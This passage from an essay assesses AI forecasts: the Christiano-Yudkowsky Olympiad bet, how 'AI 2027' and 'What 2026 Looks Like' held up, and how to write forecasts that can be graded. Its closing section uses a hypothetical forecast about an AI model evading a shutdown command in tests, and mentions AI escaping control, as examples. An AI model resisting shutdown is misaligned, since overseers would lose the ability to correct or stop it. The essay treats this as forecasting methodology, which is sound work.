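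Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included so many problems of easy or medium difficulty. Christiano had thought that an AI with four attempts would probably get one easy year. The easy exam matters when using the bet to compare the bettors' judgement.

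Whether a result closes a question also depends on the test conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that extra time, teamwork or a leader who submits only the best answers could lift a team from below bronze to gold. Christiano's terms limited the time and ruled out picking the best of many complete attempts. They did not cover hints, and Google had given its model some general hints about Olympiad problems.

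Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was also better than the forecasts from a large 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave this outcome 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across the 38 questions with known outcomes, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. Winning one bet about mathematics is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky is right about extinction. After the market resolved, one reader of Christiano's post admitted losing track of what had caused the disagreement.

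### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

A scenario is harder to grade than a bet because it makes many claims in ordinary prose. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and later put it at about 75 per cent, but individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5.

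Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because 7 of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which they thought less central than what AI can do. The reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the method before they knew the results.

Although the forecast was numerical, there was some doubt about what it had been. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of coding task that a model can finish 80 per cent of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. A literal reading favours the published curve, since that is what readers saw. The authors gave both figures and explained the error.

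The predictions written in prose were harder to judge. In the scenario, chatbots in late 2025 no longer cause incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, when one told a user to die. A footnote limited this to behaviour that users had not encouraged. Then Grok called itself MechaHitler, partly in response to users and partly on its own, and the authors could not decide how much that counted. They had also written that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader, who had taken this to mean every day or week, gave them a B or B minus.

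Another reader made a broader complaint on the LessWrong copy of the grading, telling Lifland and Kokotajlo that people can grade forecasts of test scores and revenue, but that "the model was aligned" is hard to grade until something goes wrong. This is a serious limitation in a text about risk, because the claims that are easiest to check are mostly about how capable AI will be.

By November 2026, *AI 2027* looked too slow on at least one measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously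 given even odds of one arriving before 2029. Under their definition, this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. That is clearer than "superintelligence", but no company is likely to face the choice, so somebody will have to estimate when the milestone has been reached.

Changes in forecasts are easy to misreport. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles contained substantial errors about their group's forecasts, which had moved later over the previous year. A critic accusing the group of moving the goalposts should therefore work from its dated public forecasts, not from the news coverage.

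### How "What 2026 Looks Like" did

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions from the first three years. By its yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The success rate is 54 per cent if the middle group counts as wrong and 80 per cent if it counts as right. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are one too low. A commenter noticed, and then wrongly concluded that there must have been 37 predictions.)

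The evaluator spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition. One of the most impressive predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The evaluator compared this with a model that had used less than a tenth as many, until a commenter pointed to one that had used 3 × 10²⁵. So even when a prediction includes an exact number, its score can depend on which source the grader picks.

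Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's essay with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and agents that use computers, and he was roughly right about when they would arrive. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He wrongly expected new chip factories to open faster than they did and AI agents to learn their skills from games such as Diplomacy.

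Some of the successful predictions need a little interpretation. Kokotajlo wrote about "bureaucracies" of AI models, which he and Collier take to mean what people now call agent frameworks, in which several models call on one another and check each other's work. The match seems fair because he described how the parts would work together and didn't just name them.

They disagreed about whether the failures showed a pattern. Collier suggested that he had overestimated how fast things would happen in the physical world. He replied that he had been wrong about chip factories but had predicted no self-driving cars, so one bad forecast didn't show a general bias. Collier's reading goes beyond what he wrote, although he was wrong about the factories on either account.

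His worst prediction was that AI propaganda would split the internet, with political and religious groups each using their own technology. In 2025 he joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter might mean things were "basically on track". By 2026 he said the prediction had failed, because plenty of people on the left still used the site. But he also thought AI propaganda might be as widespread as he had feared without anyone realising it. A reader argued that he had been right all along, because chatbots and recommendation systems now shape opinion in less visible ways. But the essay had described visible division, which did not happen, so the reader was defending a different prediction.

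Summaries can lose these details quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* declared that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately retracted this and listed several mistakes. Someone who quotes only the first sentence will start a new dispute about what he predicted. Kokotajlo said he had never been confident that everything in the story would happen. That is reasonable for a story, but it leaves graders without a probability for any single event, so they can't tell whether 19 out of 35 was better or worse than he expected.

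### Writing a claim that people can grade

Suppose someone writes today that advanced AI will resist being shut down. In 2030 one reader may say that this has happened, because a model ignored a stop command in a laboratory test. Another may say that the model wasn't advanced, or that the test encouraged it. The author could prevent most of this by writing something like the following, in which all the details are invented:

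> There is a 60 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2028, Britain's AI Security Institute will report that a publicly available model evaded a shutdown command in at least 1 per cent of runs, in a test in which the model was neither told to keep running nor offered a reward for doing so. If the institute publishes no such test by then, the forecast is void.

The claim has one deadline, a threshold, a source and a rule for what happens if the source is missing. It describes behaviour without using words such as "rogue" or "aligned", which people could later stretch. It also excludes the most likely innocent explanations. The author should still name a judge for cases nobody foresaw. One question in the 2022 forecasting tournament did this by asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. A named person can settle arguments that a definition leaves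 open, but may die, change their mind or refuse to answer, so it helps to name a second.

The author should look for someone who disagrees and record that person's probability. If the author gives the shutdown forecast 60 per cent and a critic gives it 20, the event would triple the odds in favour of the author's view (0.6 / 0.2). If it didn't happen, those odds would halve (0.4 / 0.8). If the critic also says 60 per cent, the result can't favour either view, and they should look for another forecast. Yudkowsky and Christiano found this difficult, and their best attempt produced only one bit of evidence.

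It also helps to write down beforehand what each result would and would not show, as Christiano did. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that even a gold medal for one of Google's specialised systems might reveal nothing new if the problems needed little creativity. Because Epoch published this objection before the medals, nobody could accuse it of inventing the objection afterwards. The shutdown forecast could similarly include a note that a success would support the view that training can produce unwanted aims, but would not show that such an AI could escape human control.

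A single precise forecast can miss what its author cares about. A model might obey every shutdown command and still be dangerous in some other way, so an author needs several forecasts, including some about behaviour outside tests. An author who prefers to write a scenario can mark which sentences are forecasts and give each a probability. Authors should keep the original wording in place and record any changes in dated notes beside it.

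The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone still can't be graded, but an author who believes it can say which findings before one is built would make it less likely, and by how much. For example, the author might write in 2026: "I put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent if someone builds a superintelligence with current methods. If safeguards developed on weaker models keep working on each of the next three generations, without major changes, I will lower that to 60 per cent." A reader in 2030 could check whether the safeguards had kept working and, if so, whether the author had lowered the estimate.
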